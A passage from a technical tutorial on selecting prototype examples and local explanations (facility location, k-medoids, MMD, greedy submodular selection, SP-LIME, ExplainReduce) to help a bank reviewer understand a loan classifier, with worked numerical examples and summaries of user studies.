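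The choice of R can matter more than the weight. Suppose quality is the density total from the start of this section and R is total pairwise distance. The scores are then:

- {1, 2}: 5.0 + γ
- {1, 11}: 4.4 + 10γ
- {1, 30}: 3.6 + 29γ

The criterion selects the near-duplicates when γ is below 0.05, {1, 30} when γ is between 0.05 and 0.2, and {0, 30} when γ is above 0.2. No value of γ selects {1, 11}, so the bank cannot get one example from each of the two groups by adjusting the weight.

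If the formula instead subtracts γ times the similarity between the two examples, {1, 2} scores 5.0 − 0.8γ, {1, 10} scores 4.4 and {1, 30} scores 3.6. The formula now selects {1, 10} or {1, 11} for every γ above 0.75. MMD ranks pairs from this pool exactly as this formula does with γ = 3.

Bilmes points out a weakness in scores that add up similarity to the pool and subtract redundancy. If one case in the pool resembles many others, the algorithm may choose several examples only because they resemble that case. His remedy is to cap the total similarity that any one case can contribute. Facility location already limits this effect, because it counts only each case's similarity to its closest example.

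The other way is to put quality inside the determinant. Kulesza and Taskar multiply each similarity by the quality of both examples, so each entry in the matrix becomes q(a) × s(a, b) × q(b). The determinant then splits into two factors:

(product of q(a)²) × det(s(a, b))

The first factor rises with quality and the second with diversity. Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum, 2 Σ log q(a) + log det(s(a, b)). *Determinantal Point Process Approximation under Positive and Negative Dependence* (2026) uses the same split, with one quality score per case and one similarity per pair. The bank's 5,000 applications therefore need 5,000 quality scores and about 12.5 million similarities. The bank can change the quality scores without changing the similarities, but it cannot choose the similarities freely. If one application closely resembles a second and the second closely resembles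 a third, the matrix requires the first and third to be fairly similar too.

Using the density totals as quality scores breaks the tie among the six points. The pair {1, 10} scores (2.6 × 1.8)² × 1 = 21.9, well ahead of {1, 30} with 2.6² = 6.8. But {0, 2}, which takes both examples from the same group, comes close with (2.4 × 2.4)² × 0.64 = 21.2. If the bank squared the quality scores to give them more weight, {0, 2} would win. Trying a few scalings of the quality score would therefore help before trusting the result.

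### How one far point takes over

Criteria that reward only diversity tend to select outliers. Criteria that measure how well the examples cover the pool can also select them if they use unbounded distances, because the penalty for one distant point can exceed the combined penalty for all the ordinary cases. Bounded similarity limits the penalty for any one point, which keeps a single outlier from outweighing the bulk of the pool.

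Moving the outlier from 30 to 27 changes which pair k-medoids selects. The k-medoids cost of {1, 11} falls from 22 to 19, while the lowest cost for a pair that includes the outlier stays at 20, so the outlier drops out of the set. Facility location, by contrast, ranks {1, 10} and {1, 11} above all other pairs for any outlier position beyond 16.

Pool size also affects whether k-medoids selects an outlier. In a large pool, a lone outlier adds little to the total distance, so k-medoids usually leaves it out. This may explain why k-medoids selected the outlier here but ignored outliers in Drosou and Pitoura's clustered dataset. Suppose each of the five ordinary points stood for ten applications and 30 still stood for one. The total distance for {2, 30} would rise to 200, while the total for {1, 11} would be only 30 + 19 = 49. The k-centre scores would not change, so k-centre would still select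 {2, 30}.

An experiment on larger pools fits this explanation. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) compared the two criteria for choosing which images a person should label to train a classifier. Each method started with 20 random images and added up to 128 more from pools of 1,297 and 2,000 images of handwritten digits. On the larger pool, k-centre left the average image further from its nearest labelled example than random selection did, because it chose isolated images. On both pools, k-medoids gave lower test error than random selection. It also left fewer images whose nearest labelled example showed a different digit.

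That last measure is relevant to the reviewer, who may judge a new application by the example it most resembles. But the study tested how well classifiers learned, not what people understood, and k-centre did not do poorly in every test. When Equilbey retrained a small neural network after each round of selection, k-centre also beat random selection on the digit images. On an artificial pool with two overlapping classes, the choice of method made little difference.

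*Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which proposed k-centre for choosing images to label, limits the effect of outliers by letting the algorithm leave a set number of cases uncovered. If it can ignore one of the six points, the other five are all within 1 of an example in {1, 10}. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (2022) instead fixes the radius and tries to cover as much of the pool as possible. With a radius of 1, {1, 10} covers five of the six points and {1, 30} covers four. The paper recommends a fixed radius for small budgets and k-centre for large ones, and ten examples for a pool of 5,000 applications is a very small budget.

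Facility location keeps outliers out of the selection only if similarity falls to 0 at a short enough distance. Suppose it reached 0 at a distance of 50 instead of 5. No two points in the pool are that far apart, so the facility location score would become 6 minus one-fiftieth of the total distance that k-medoids minimises. Both criteria would then select the same pair, {2, 30}. For these six points, facility location switches to that pair once the cut-off passes 17. The bank should therefore check how its similarity measure behaves at long distances before relying on facility location to exclude outliers.

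### When the far point is the dangerous one

Now suppose that 30 is an application with no income filled in, and that the classifier approves any application like it. The pool contains only one because few applicants have noticed this flaw. Facility location and MMD would wrongly leave out this far point and show the reviewer two ordinary applications, so she might recommend keeping a classifier that approves anyone who leaves the income field empty.

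In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) show that a set of typical examples can hide part of a model's behaviour. They trained a neural network to recognise rotated handwritten digits and used three methods to choose six prototypes per digit. They measured non-representativeness as the average mismatch between the digit and the network's output on that digit's prototypes, and diversity using the distances between the prototypes.

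| Measure | k-medoids | MMD | ProtoDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-representativeness | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Diversity | 8.81 | 9.59 | 11.01 |

The k-medoids prototypes suggested that the network recognizes a 4 only if it has an open top and thin strokes. The set chosen with MMD included a 4 with a closed top, so this rule is too narrow. The ProtoDash set suggested that the network may confuse 7 with 2, and 4 with 5. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez did not test whether people learned more from the diverse sets, and their diversity measure favors outliers, as total pairwise distance does. Still, a reviewer who saw only the k-medoids prototypes would have had little reason to suspect the network's mistakes.

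Drosou and Pitoura argue for covering distant cases because they want users of search results to have a complete view of what is available. Their method requires every item to lie within a chosen radius of an example, and no two examples to lie within that radius of each other. With a radius of 5, the six points need three examples, one from each group. The radius determines the number of examples, so a reviewer who can look at only a fixed number may have to accept a wider radius.

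If the reviewer can look at three examples, the criteria conflict much less, because the set {1, 10, 30} is among the best under k-medoids, k-centre, facility location, MMD and the log-determinant. Choosing between criteria is hard when the pool contains more kinds of case than the number of examples the reviewer can look at.

With two examples, the bank can give the dangerous case more weight. This is easy to do in facility location by multiplying each case's contribution by how much the case matters. If 30 has weight w and the others have weight 1, {1, 30} scores 2.6 + w against 4.4 for {1, 10}. The outlier enters the set once w exceeds 1.8, for example if a mistake on it costs twice as much as an ordinary mistake.

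Weighting by harm is safer than switching to k-centre. An application with a mistyped income of nine billion is also far from the others, so distance alone cannot distinguish it from the one with the empty box. To do that, the bank has to look at what the classifier did with each application and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

| Criterion | What it rewards | Effect on outliers | When to use it |
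|---|---|---|---|
| Density ranking | Cases that are typical one by one | Leaves them out | To find a single typical case |
| k-medoids | A short average distance to the nearest example | Can include one in a small pool; usually passes over a lone one in a large pool | For everyday behaviour in a large pool |
| k-centre | No case far from an example | Tends to include them | When every case needs an example nearby, after removing data errors |
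| Total pairwise distance | Examples far from one another | Strongly favours them | To see the extremes of the pool |
| Facility location | A similar example for as much of the pool as possible | Leaves them out until larger groups have examples, unless they carry extra weight | As a starting point for a general overview |
| MMD | The same mix of cases as the pool | Leaves them out when the budget is small | When examples should show how common each kind of case is |
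| Log-determinant | Examples unlike one another | Gives no protection without a quality score | When a trustworthy quality score exists and repetition is the main worry |

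## Computing the selection and fixing its size

The bank can use a criterion to score any set of examples, but it still has to find a set that scores well. With six points and two examples, it can score all 15 pairs. With 1,000 applications and ten examples, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, and a computer that scored a billion of them every second would need more than eight million years. For the bank's pool of 5,000 applications, there are about 2.7 × 10³⁰ possible sets of ten.

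Finding the best set is NP-hard for facility location, k-medoids and many other criteria, so a method that is fast on every pool is unlikely to exist. Such a method would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Exact methods that rule out many sets at once work on some pools, but their running time is hard to predict. The usual approach is to use an algorithm that quickly finds a good set, though not necessarily the best one. For some criteria, there is a proof of how good that set must be.

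### Gains that shrink

The gain of an example is the amount it adds to the score of a set. A score f is submodular if an example's gain never grows as the set gets larger. In symbols, if set B contains everything in set A and e is an example outside B, then

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

A score is monotone if adding an example never lowers it.

Facility location has both properties. With the same points as before (0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 30) and similarity falling from 1 to 0 over a distance of 5, adding point 0 to the empty set gains 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. Adding it after point 1 gains only 0.2, because point 1 already represents that group and only point 0 itself gets a closer match. In any pool, a new example helps a case only if it is closer than the closest example so far, so the gain from adding it can shrink or stay the same as the set grows, but never increase.

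Total pairwise distance is monotone but not submodular, since adding point 0 to the empty set increases it by nothing, while adding the same point to {30} increases it by 30. The log-determinant is submodular but not monotone. K-medoids minimizes total distance, so the theory applies to the reduction in that distance rather than the total itself.

### Greedy selection and its guarantee

Greedy selection builds the set one example at a time:

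1. Start with an empty set.
2. Calculate the gain of every case not yet in the set.
3. Add the case with the largest gain, breaking ties arbitrarily.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set reaches the budget.

On the six points, facility location gives these gains:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 30 | Point added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | **2.6** | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
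| 2 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | **1.8** | 1.8 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | **1.0** | 30 |
| 4 | **0.2** | – | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | – | 0 |

The first two picks here are one of the best pairs, but greedy selection does not always find one. In a pool of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6, it first picks the middle point, 3, which scores 3.0. Any second pick raises the score to 3.8, while {1, 5} scores 4.2. Greedy selection cannot reach that pair because it never removes a pick.

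Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if the score is monotone and submodular and the empty set scores 0, a greedy set of k examples scores at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k times the best possible score for k examples. This bound is 75% for two examples and 65% for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In the pool of five points, greedy selection reached 90% of the best score.

To prove this, suppose the best set of k examples scores OPT and the greedy set so far, S, scores f(S). Adding the best set to S would raise the score to at least OPT, because the score is monotone. The score is also submodular, so the gains from adding each of those k examples to S separately must sum to at least OPT − f(S). At least one of them therefore adds (OPT − f(S))/k or more. Greedy selection adds the example with the largest gain, so each round closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to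 OPT. After k rounds, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

The bank can also use this argument to check a particular result. The best possible score is at most the score of the greedy set plus the k largest gains still available. The greedy set {1, 10} scores 4.4, and the two largest remaining gains are 1.0 and 0.2. No pair can therefore score more than 5.6, so {1, 10} scores at least 78% of the best possible.

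A better guarantee takes much more computation. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied algorithms that try every set of the first few examples and complete each one greedily. For a budget of ten, trying every first example raises the guarantee from 65% to 69%, but multiplies the computation by roughly the size of the pool. They also proved that no algorithm limited to that order of computation can guarantee more.

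The proof assumes that the budget is the only limit on the set. If the bank scores all the applications together but requires five approvals and five refusals, the application with the largest gain may belong to a class that already has five examples. For limits of this kind, *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* (2021) gives a guarantee of one half for an algorithm that improves a set by swapping examples in and out. The bank can also avoid the problem by treating approvals and refusals as separate pools with a budget of five each.

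### A high score and a poor explanation

The guarantee covers only the score, not what the reviewer will understand. Suppose ten examples matched 4,750 of the bank's applications perfectly but had no similarity to the 250 from self-employed applicants. The set would reach 95% of the maximum facility location score, but the reviewer would learn nothing about how the classifier treats self-employed people.

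The percentage can also be almost meaningless if similarity falls off slowly. With a cut-off at 50 instead of 5, the best pair from the six points, {2, 30}, scores 5.6. The worst pair, {0, 1}, leaves half the pool at least nine away from the nearest example but still scores 5.02, about 90% of the best. Every pair in the pool satisfies the guarantee, so the bank can't use it to choose between them.

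### Faster algorithms for larger pools

Plain greedy selection is fast enough for the bank. Ten rounds over 5,000 applications require computing about 50,000 gains, each of which compares one candidate with the whole pool. The total is about 250 million comparisons, which take seconds on an ordinary laptop. Memory is a tighter limit. At four bytes per number, a table of all the similarities takes 0.1 GB for 5,000 cases, 10 GB for 50,000 and 4,000 GB for a million. With a very large pool, the simplest remedy is to run the algorithm on a random sample of, say, 20,000 cases. A group that makes up 5% of the pool would have about 1,000 members in the sample, but a rare case would probably be left out.

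Lazy greedy selection produces the same set with less computation. Since gains never grow, a candidate's gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. The algorithm sorts the candidates by their last known gain and recalculates from the top. As soon as a recalculated gain is at least as large as every other gain on the list, it adds that candidate without recalculating the rest. In the second round on the six points, it recalculates points 0 and 2, which both fall from 2.4 to 0.2, and then point 10, which stays at 1.8 and joins the set. The first three picks take 11 calculations instead of 15. Savings are often much larger in big pools, but none are guaranteed.

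Stochastic greedy selection looks at only a random sample of candidates in each round and adds the best one. The sample size is (n/k) × ln(1/ε), where n is the size of the pool and ε is the loss the user will accept. *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (2014), which introduced the method, proved that the expected score is at least (1 − 1/e − ε) times the best possible score. In the paper's experiments, which included choosing representative examples, the method was much faster than lazy greedy selection and scored nearly as well.

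The method calculates the same total number of gains whatever the budget, so it saves the most computation when the budget is large. With ε = 0.1 and a pool of 5,000, it calculates about 11,500 gains whether the user wants ten examples or 100. Plain greedy selection needs about 50,000 for ten and almost 500,000 for 100. The reviewer wants only ten, so the method would save her little computation, and its random sampling could miss an important application. Even if the bank gave one dangerous application so much weight that it had the largest gain in every round, there is a 7% chance that it would not appear in any of the ten samples.

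The standard algorithm for k-medoids starts with a reasonable set and tries swapping each example for each case outside the set. It makes a swap that lowers the total distance and continues until no swap helps. This can repair a greedy mistake. If greedy selection has chosen {1, 3} from the pool of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6, the total distance is 6. Swapping 3 for 5 lowers it to 4, the lowest possible. In other pools, the algorithm may stop before it finds the best set, because improving the result might require two swaps at once. One pass over the bank's pool tries 49,900 swaps, each of which affects the distances of up to 5,000 cases, and the algorithm usually needs several passes.

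For a determinantal point process, greedy selection adds the case that most increases the log-determinant. A good implementation records how much of each candidate the chosen examples already account for, and updates that record after each pick. It needs only the similarities between the candidates and the chosen examples, about 50,000 for the bank instead of 25 million, so the method can handle very large pools. The quality scores may take more computation, since some, such as density totals, require every similarity in the pool.

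The 63% guarantee does not apply here because the log-determinant is not monotone. *Instance Specific Approximations for Submodular Maximization* describes a randomised version of greedy selection with a guarantee of 1/e, or 37%, for non-monotone scores. But that guarantee assumes that scores are never negative, and a log-determinant can be negative.

| Method | Work for ten examples from 5,000 cases | Suitable pool |
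|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | About 50,000 gains | Up to tens of thousands |
| Lazy greedy | 5,000 gains in the first round, usually far fewer afterwards | Up to tens of thousands; a good default |
| Stochastic greedy (ε = 0.1) | About 11,500 gains | Large pools with large budgets |
| k-medoids with swaps | 49,900 swaps per pass | Up to several thousand |
| Greedy determinantal selection | About 50,000 similarities, plus the quality scores | Hundreds of thousands or more, if quality scores are cheap |

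The pool sizes are rough and assume a single ordinary computer. For a pool like the bank's, even the oldest of these algorithms is fast enough, and the harder decision is how many examples to show.

### Reading the size off the gains

Each pick in a greedy selection stays in the set, so the bank can run the algorithm once for 15 or 20 examples and decide afterwards where to cut the list. With k-medoids, it has to rerun the algorithm for each size, because the best small set may not be part of the best larger one. In the pool of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 6, the best single example is 3, which is in none of the best pairs.

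The gains show how much each further example would add. On the six points they are 2.6, 1.8, 1.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The third pick is the outlier, 30. It is not in the best pair under facility location, but once both groups have an example, adding it gains more than adding any other point. A larger budget can therefore bring in outliers even when the criterion leaves them out of smaller selections.

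A common rule is to stop where the gains drop sharply. On the six points, this rule gives the wrong answer if the aim is to avoid outliers, because the steepest relative drop, from 1.0 to 0.2, comes just after the outlier is picked. The rule works better in larger pools. If each of the five ordinary points stood for ten applications and 30 still stood for one, the gains would be 26, 18, 2, 2, 2 and 1. They would drop sharply after the second pick, the next three picks would be near-duplicates of the first two, and the outlier would come last. In a large pool, then, a budget that is too large may add near-duplicates before it adds outliers.

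Software often has its own stopping rule, but it may be too weak. The stochastic greedy algorithm in *Submodlib* (2022), a software library for this kind of selection, stops early only if the best gain is zero or negative. It never stops early on the six points, because even the sixth pick gains 0.2. The same rule would stop a log-determinant selection before its first pick if the examples had no quality scores, because the determinant for a single example is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

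Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the score for each example chosen. With a penalty of 1.1, the third pick on the six points has a net gain of −0.1, so the algorithm stops at two. ProtoSelect, a prototype selection method in Seldon's *alibi.prototypes* package, does this and treats the number of prototypes the user requests as a maximum. Its default penalty is one divided by the size of the pool, or 0.0002 for 5,000 applications. That is enough to exclude prototypes that add nothing, but the bank would have to raise it to keep out lone outliers.

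The bank can also require each example to represent a minimum number of cases. It matches every application to its most similar example and counts the matches. For {1, 10, 30} the counts are 3, 2 and 1, so a minimum of two removes the outlier. In the pool of 5,000, a minimum of 50 would exclude a stray application with a mistyped income but still allow an example that represents the 250 self-employed applicants. It would also exclude the single application with no income filled in, which the classifier wrongly approves. If the bank knows of such a case, it should show the case separately and label it as an exception.

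Whatever the size of the set, the reviewer should see how many cases each example represents. Otherwise, an example that represents 3,000 applications looks just as important as one that represents 30. Seldon's software draws each prototype image at a size proportional to the logarithm of the number of training cases that are closest to it and belong to the same class. On that scale, an image representing 3,000 cases is only about 2.4 times as large as one representing 30, so a printed number is clearer.

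The bank should leave applications that have no similarity to any example out of the count and report them separately. It should also report how often the classifier made the same decision on the counted applications as on the example. The reviewer learns much more from "stands for 400 applications, of which the classifier refused 390" than from "refused" alone. If the classifier had refused only 240 of the 400, she would know that the example is a poor guide to its group.

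### How many examples people can use

There is little evidence on how many examples people can use, and some of it concerns explanations of single decisions. Demajo, Vella and Dingli (2021), in *An Explanation Framework for Interpretable Credit Scoring*, interviewed seven loan and risk officers at financial institutions in Malta. The officers saw a loan application, a model's decision on it and two similar past applications, called prototypes. These two had the largest weights of the six prototypes that ProtoDash had selected. Only two of the seven officers thought two prototypes were enough, and most said three or four would have been more useful.

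This was a preference, and the study did not test whether the officers would have done better with more. The prototypes also explained only one decision, and a set that describes the whole classifier has more to convey, so three or four may well be too few for the reviewer. It is also unclear whether a shortage of examples was the main problem. The officers gave the prototypes 3.3 out of 5 for clarifying the decision, compared with 4.1 for a short rule, and two of them objected to comparing loan applications at all, because every case is different. They were also unfamiliar with the dataset, which made all the explanations harder to follow.

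Algorithms often return more examples than researchers want to show. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), ProtoDash produced more than ten prototypes for each class in two models, one of loan defaults and one of staff resignations. Participants saw only the prototype with the largest weight in each class. A single prototype is easy to read, but it cannot show that a model refuses people for more than one reason.

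*Overlooked and Underutilized* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) still lists the number of prototypes as an open problem for tabular data such as loan applications. It argues that methods with good predictive performance tend to produce too many prototypes for a lay user, and cites the old estimate that people can hold seven items in working memory, plus or minus two. That estimate doesn't directly limit the size of a set, because the reviewer can take notes and go back to earlier examples. It may matter more for the number of features shown in each example. As the paper points out, people take in a picture at a glance but have to read a table row value by value. Ten applications with 24 features each have 240 values in total, so showing only the features that matter may help the reviewer more than cutting the set from ten examples to seven.

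Karolczak and Stefanowski call for experiments that measure how the size of an explanation affects people's performance and response time. The bank could run a small experiment of this kind by giving some reviewers five examples and others ten, then comparing how accurately and how quickly they predict the classifier's decisions on new applications.

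## Choosing predictions whose explanations cover what the model relies on

The bank can attach a local explanation to each of the ten applications to show the reviewer the reasons for the decisions. It can also use local explanations to choose which applications to show. The criterion is then how many of the features the model uses appear in at least one chosen explanation, rather than how many cases in the pool have a similar example nearby. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed this approach in 2016. They mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes and still missed the serious problems in its data.

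### From LIME to SP-LIME

LIME explains one prediction by altering the input and observing how the output changes. For a text, it makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, runs the model on each copy and gives the copies closest to the original the most weight. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, using no more than a set number of words. The linear model's weight for each word shows how strongly that word pushed the prediction, and in which direction. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words. It works with any classifier because it needs only the model's outputs. However, running the model so many times is slow. In 2016, explaining one prediction took about three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes for a large image network. At those speeds, 5,000 loan applications would take about four hours and 5,000 images about five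 weeks.

SP-LIME (the SP stands for "submodular pick") selects cases in four steps:

1. Explain every case in the pool with LIME.
2. Put the weights in a table W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature, and drop the minus signs.
3. Give each feature j a global importance, which is the square root of its column total: Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).
4. Run greedy selection on the coverage score.

The coverage score of a set V is

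c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ, summed over every feature j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for at least one case i in V

The square root limits the advantage of common features. At equal weights, a feature that appears in 100 explanations counts only ten times as much as one that appears in a single explanation. The score is monotone and submodular, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection applies.

In an example with five explanations, A to E, every feature used has a weight of 1. Feature 2 appears in four explanations, so its importance is √4 = 2. Feature 3 appears in two, so its importance is √2 ≈ 1.41. Features 1, 4 and 5 appear in one each, so each has an importance of 1.

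| Explanation | Features used | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| B | 2, 3 | **3.41** | – | – |
| C | 2, 3 | 3.41 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 4, 5 | 2.00 | **2.00** | – |

B and C tie in the first round, and the algorithm picks B. C and D would then add no coverage, while E still has a gain of 2, so the algorithm picks E next. Together, B and E cover every feature except feature 1. Ranking the explanations individually would have selected B and C, which are identical.

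After a third pick, A, every feature is covered and the remaining gains are all zero, so any further picks are arbitrary. With loan data, this can happen after the first pick. If an application has ten features and LIME gives all ten some weight, that application covers everything, and the choice of the other nine examples depends on how the software breaks ties. The bank should therefore limit each explanation to the three or four features that matter most.

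### Rare features, tiny weights and lost signs

If we add a sixth explanation, F, with four features that no other explanation uses, its gain is 4, so SP-LIME picks it first, ahead of B. With a budget of two, the reviewer would see F and B, and she would learn nothing from F about the other five cases.

A larger pool weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose A to E each stood for ten applications and F still stood for one. B would come first with a gain of 10.8, followed by E with 6.3 and F with 4.0. F would rank ahead of A, which has a gain of 3.2, even though ten applicants share feature 1 and only one has the features in F. A would overtake F only if at least 17 applicants shared feature 1.

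Giving all explanations the same length helps only at first. If F had two features of its own, its gain would be 2, well below B's 3.41. But once B is in the set, F ties with E, and in the round after that it beats A. Once the common features are covered, only cases with unusual reasons add anything. This probably matters most for text, because many documents contain words that few others do.

A reviewer sometimes needs to see an unusual reason for a prediction. Facility location did not select the one application with no income filled in. If LIME attributes that application's approval to the empty field, selecting it would increase SP-LIME's coverage even after the common features are covered. The bank could exclude oddities by ignoring any feature that appears in fewer than, say, 50 explanations, but then it would miss this application too.

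A feature also counts as covered even when its weight is tiny. Suppose Ana was refused because of debt and Ben because of time in job, and LIME gives Ana a weight of 0.60 on debt and 0.01 on time in job, and gives Ben the reverse. Picking Ana covers both features, so adding Ben would not raise the score, and the reviewer may never see anyone refused because of a short time in the job. One remedy is to credit each feature in proportion to its largest weight among the chosen examples. Ana would then get almost no credit for time in job, so Ben would still be worth adding. The score would remain submodular, so the greedy algorithm's guarantee would still hold.

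Dropping the minus signs causes a similar loss. Income may count towards approval for one applicant and towards refusal for another, but SP-LIME treats income as covered once it has selected either applicant. Giving each feature one column for positive weights and another for negative weights would distinguish the two cases.

This method is harder to apply to images, because a patch in one photograph does not correspond to a patch in another, so the columns of the table would mean nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as colour, but left the selection of images to future work. Their test with wolves and huskies used ten hand-picked pictures, so it is evidence for showing explanations but not for this way of choosing cases.

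### The 2016 experiments against random picking

Three other experiments in the same paper did compare SP-LIME with random selection. In one, simulated users had to choose the better of two classifiers of book or DVD reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, which made it look informative. It was useless in the test data, where it appeared in 10% of both classes. They then kept training pairs of random forests until the accuracies of the two forests in a pair were within 0.1% of each other on the validation data but differed by at least 5% on the test data.

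The simulated user saw explanations of a few predictions from each forest and marked every artificial feature that appeared in them. The user then distrusted any prediction that depended on a marked feature, and chose the forest with fewer distrusted predictions. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the right choice more often than LIME with random picks, and its advantage was large when the user saw only a few examples. However, the setup suits SP-LIME because this user recognises a bad feature on sight and benefits from every new one, and SP-LIME is designed to show as many important features as possible.

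The other two experiments used crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. In one, workers compared the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier, the original and the cleaned version that did better on web pages. Each worker read six documents with up to six highlighted words per classifier, then said which classifier would do better in the real world. The experiment combined two ways of explaining a prediction (LIME and a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes) with two ways of choosing documents (SP-LIME's selection method and random choice), with 100 workers in each of the four conditions. Workers did well in all four, but clearly better with SP-LIME's selection than with random documents, with both kinds of explanation.

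In the last experiment, the researchers asked workers to repair the worse classifier by marking words it should not use. Each worker saw ten documents with ten highlighted words each. Ten workers took part in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier without each worker's marked words, which gave ten new classifiers. Five more workers then marked words for each of those, and a final round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved with both SP-LIME and random picks, but more with SP-LIME. Over the three rounds, workers removed an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random picks. A round took 3.6 minutes on average.

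These results are good for a reviewer looking for features the model should not use. Ten documents with ten highlighted words each can show at most 100 different words, and randomly chosen documents show fewer because some words repeat. But both experiments with people used the same newsgroup data, whose main flaw is a set of telltale words that a non-expert can spot. Participants in these experiments did not have to predict what the classifier would do with a new document, so the results provide little evidence of whether SP-LIME's picks convey its ordinary behaviour.

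### ExplainReduce and explanations that fit other cases

An explanation can include a feature without showing the reviewer how the model treats other cases. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) choose explanations by how well they predict the model's outputs on other cases. They had noticed that neighbouring cases often have nearly interchangeable explanations, which suggested that a few could replace hundreds.

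This works because a LIME explanation is itself a small model. Ana's explanation is a weighted sum of her features, and the bank can put Clara's features into the same sum and compare the result with what the classifier does for Clara. The size of the error is the loss of Ana's explanation on Clara. ExplainReduce calculates the loss of every explanation on every case and scores a set of explanations in two ways:

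- **Coverage** is the share of cases for which at least one chosen explanation has a loss no greater than a tolerance, ε. Unlike SP-LIME's coverage, it counts cases and not features.
- **Average loss** is the mean over all cases, using the chosen explanation that fits each case best.

The method offers three greedy algorithms. Max Coverage raises the coverage as far as it can, and Min Loss lowers the average loss. Balanced maximises a mixture of the two,

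λ × coverage + (1 − λ) × (L₀ − L)/L₀

where L is the average loss of the set, L₀ is a baseline loss and λ is normally 0.5. The greedy guarantee applies to all three (for Min Loss, to the reduction in loss, as with k-medoids).

The algorithms can disagree. Suppose the bank can show only one of two explanations, P and Q, for five applications, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a baseline loss of 0.5:

| | Losses on the five applications | Coverage | Average loss | Balanced score |
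|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | **80%** | 0.26 | **0.64** |
| Q | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 40% | **0.12** | 0.58 |

Max Coverage and Balanced choose P, which describes four applicants acceptably but is badly wrong about the fifth. Min Loss chooses Q, which is not far off for any of the five. P is better if the bank tells the reviewer which applicant P is badly wrong about; otherwise, Q is better.

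An unusual case such as F affects the selection much less here than in SP-LIME. Under Max Coverage, an explanation that fits only its own case adds just one case to the coverage, however many unusual features it contains. Min Loss protects less against unusual cases when the model predicts a number, because Seppäläinen and colleagues use squared error for such models, and one enormous error can outweigh many small ones, as in k-medoids.

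They tested the method on twelve datasets, ranging from about 2,000 used cars to 266,000 jets of particles from simulated collisions. On most of them, five explanations predicted the model's outputs on new cases about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. Using more than five helped little. All three algorithms beat random picks, and Min Loss and Balanced had lower losses than Max Coverage. Starting from a random sample of 500 explanations was enough, so a bank would have to explain only 500 of its 5,000 applications, which would take 25 minutes at three seconds each.

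In two of the examples, the content of the explanations can be checked as well as their predictive accuracy. On artificial data made from four groups, each with its own linear rule, the chosen explanations closely matched the four rules. On the particle data, where a random forest classified jets as coming from quarks or gluons, four explanations agreed with known physics, such as the tendency of wide jets to come from gluons.

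Greedy selection also came close to the best possible coverage. On four datasets small enough for an exact search (choosing five of 100 LIME explanations), Max Coverage reached 97% to 99% of the optimum. Min Loss did worse on the cases used for selection, where its average loss was 1.25 to 2.1 times the optimum, but on new cases the gap was at most about 20%.

Seppäläinen and colleagues also compared Balanced with SP-LIME's selection method and two other ways of condensing local explanations: GLocalX, which merges rules, and integer programming, a form of exact optimisation. Balanced matched or beat all three on nearly every dataset, though GLocalX did slightly better on one. Balanced and SP-LIME took seconds, while the other two took hundreds or thousands of seconds. The comparison with SP-LIME somewhat favours Balanced, because it scored both methods on loss and coverage of cases, and SP-LIME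 isn't designed to improve either.

On census records, where the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, a single linear model fitted to all the data had a lower loss on new cases than even the full set of local explanations. But it covered only about 60% of cases within the tolerance, fewer than the local explanations did. The local explanations' higher loss may be partly due to how the experiment matched them to new cases. Each new case received the explanation assigned to the most similar training case, and that explanation may have been the wrong one. A bank should still try the single model first, because one list of weights is easier to read than five.

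An explanation can also predict the model's output well without giving good reasons for it. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, describe an explanation that gives every feature a weight of zero and repeats the model's output as a constant. It fits its own case perfectly but doesn't show which features the model used. Testing explanations on other cases reveals this problem if the outputs vary. But if the classifier approves 90% of applicants with high confidence, an explanation equivalent to "approve everyone" would cover 90% of the pool. The bank can guard against this by selecting equal numbers of approvals and refusals, and by looking at the weights.

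This paper does not test ExplainReduce with people. The method selects a set of linear models rather than typical cases. The bank can show the application that each explanation came from, but that applicant may be unlike most of the others the explanation fits. A more typical applicant from the same group would make a better example.

### Unstable explanations, unstable picks

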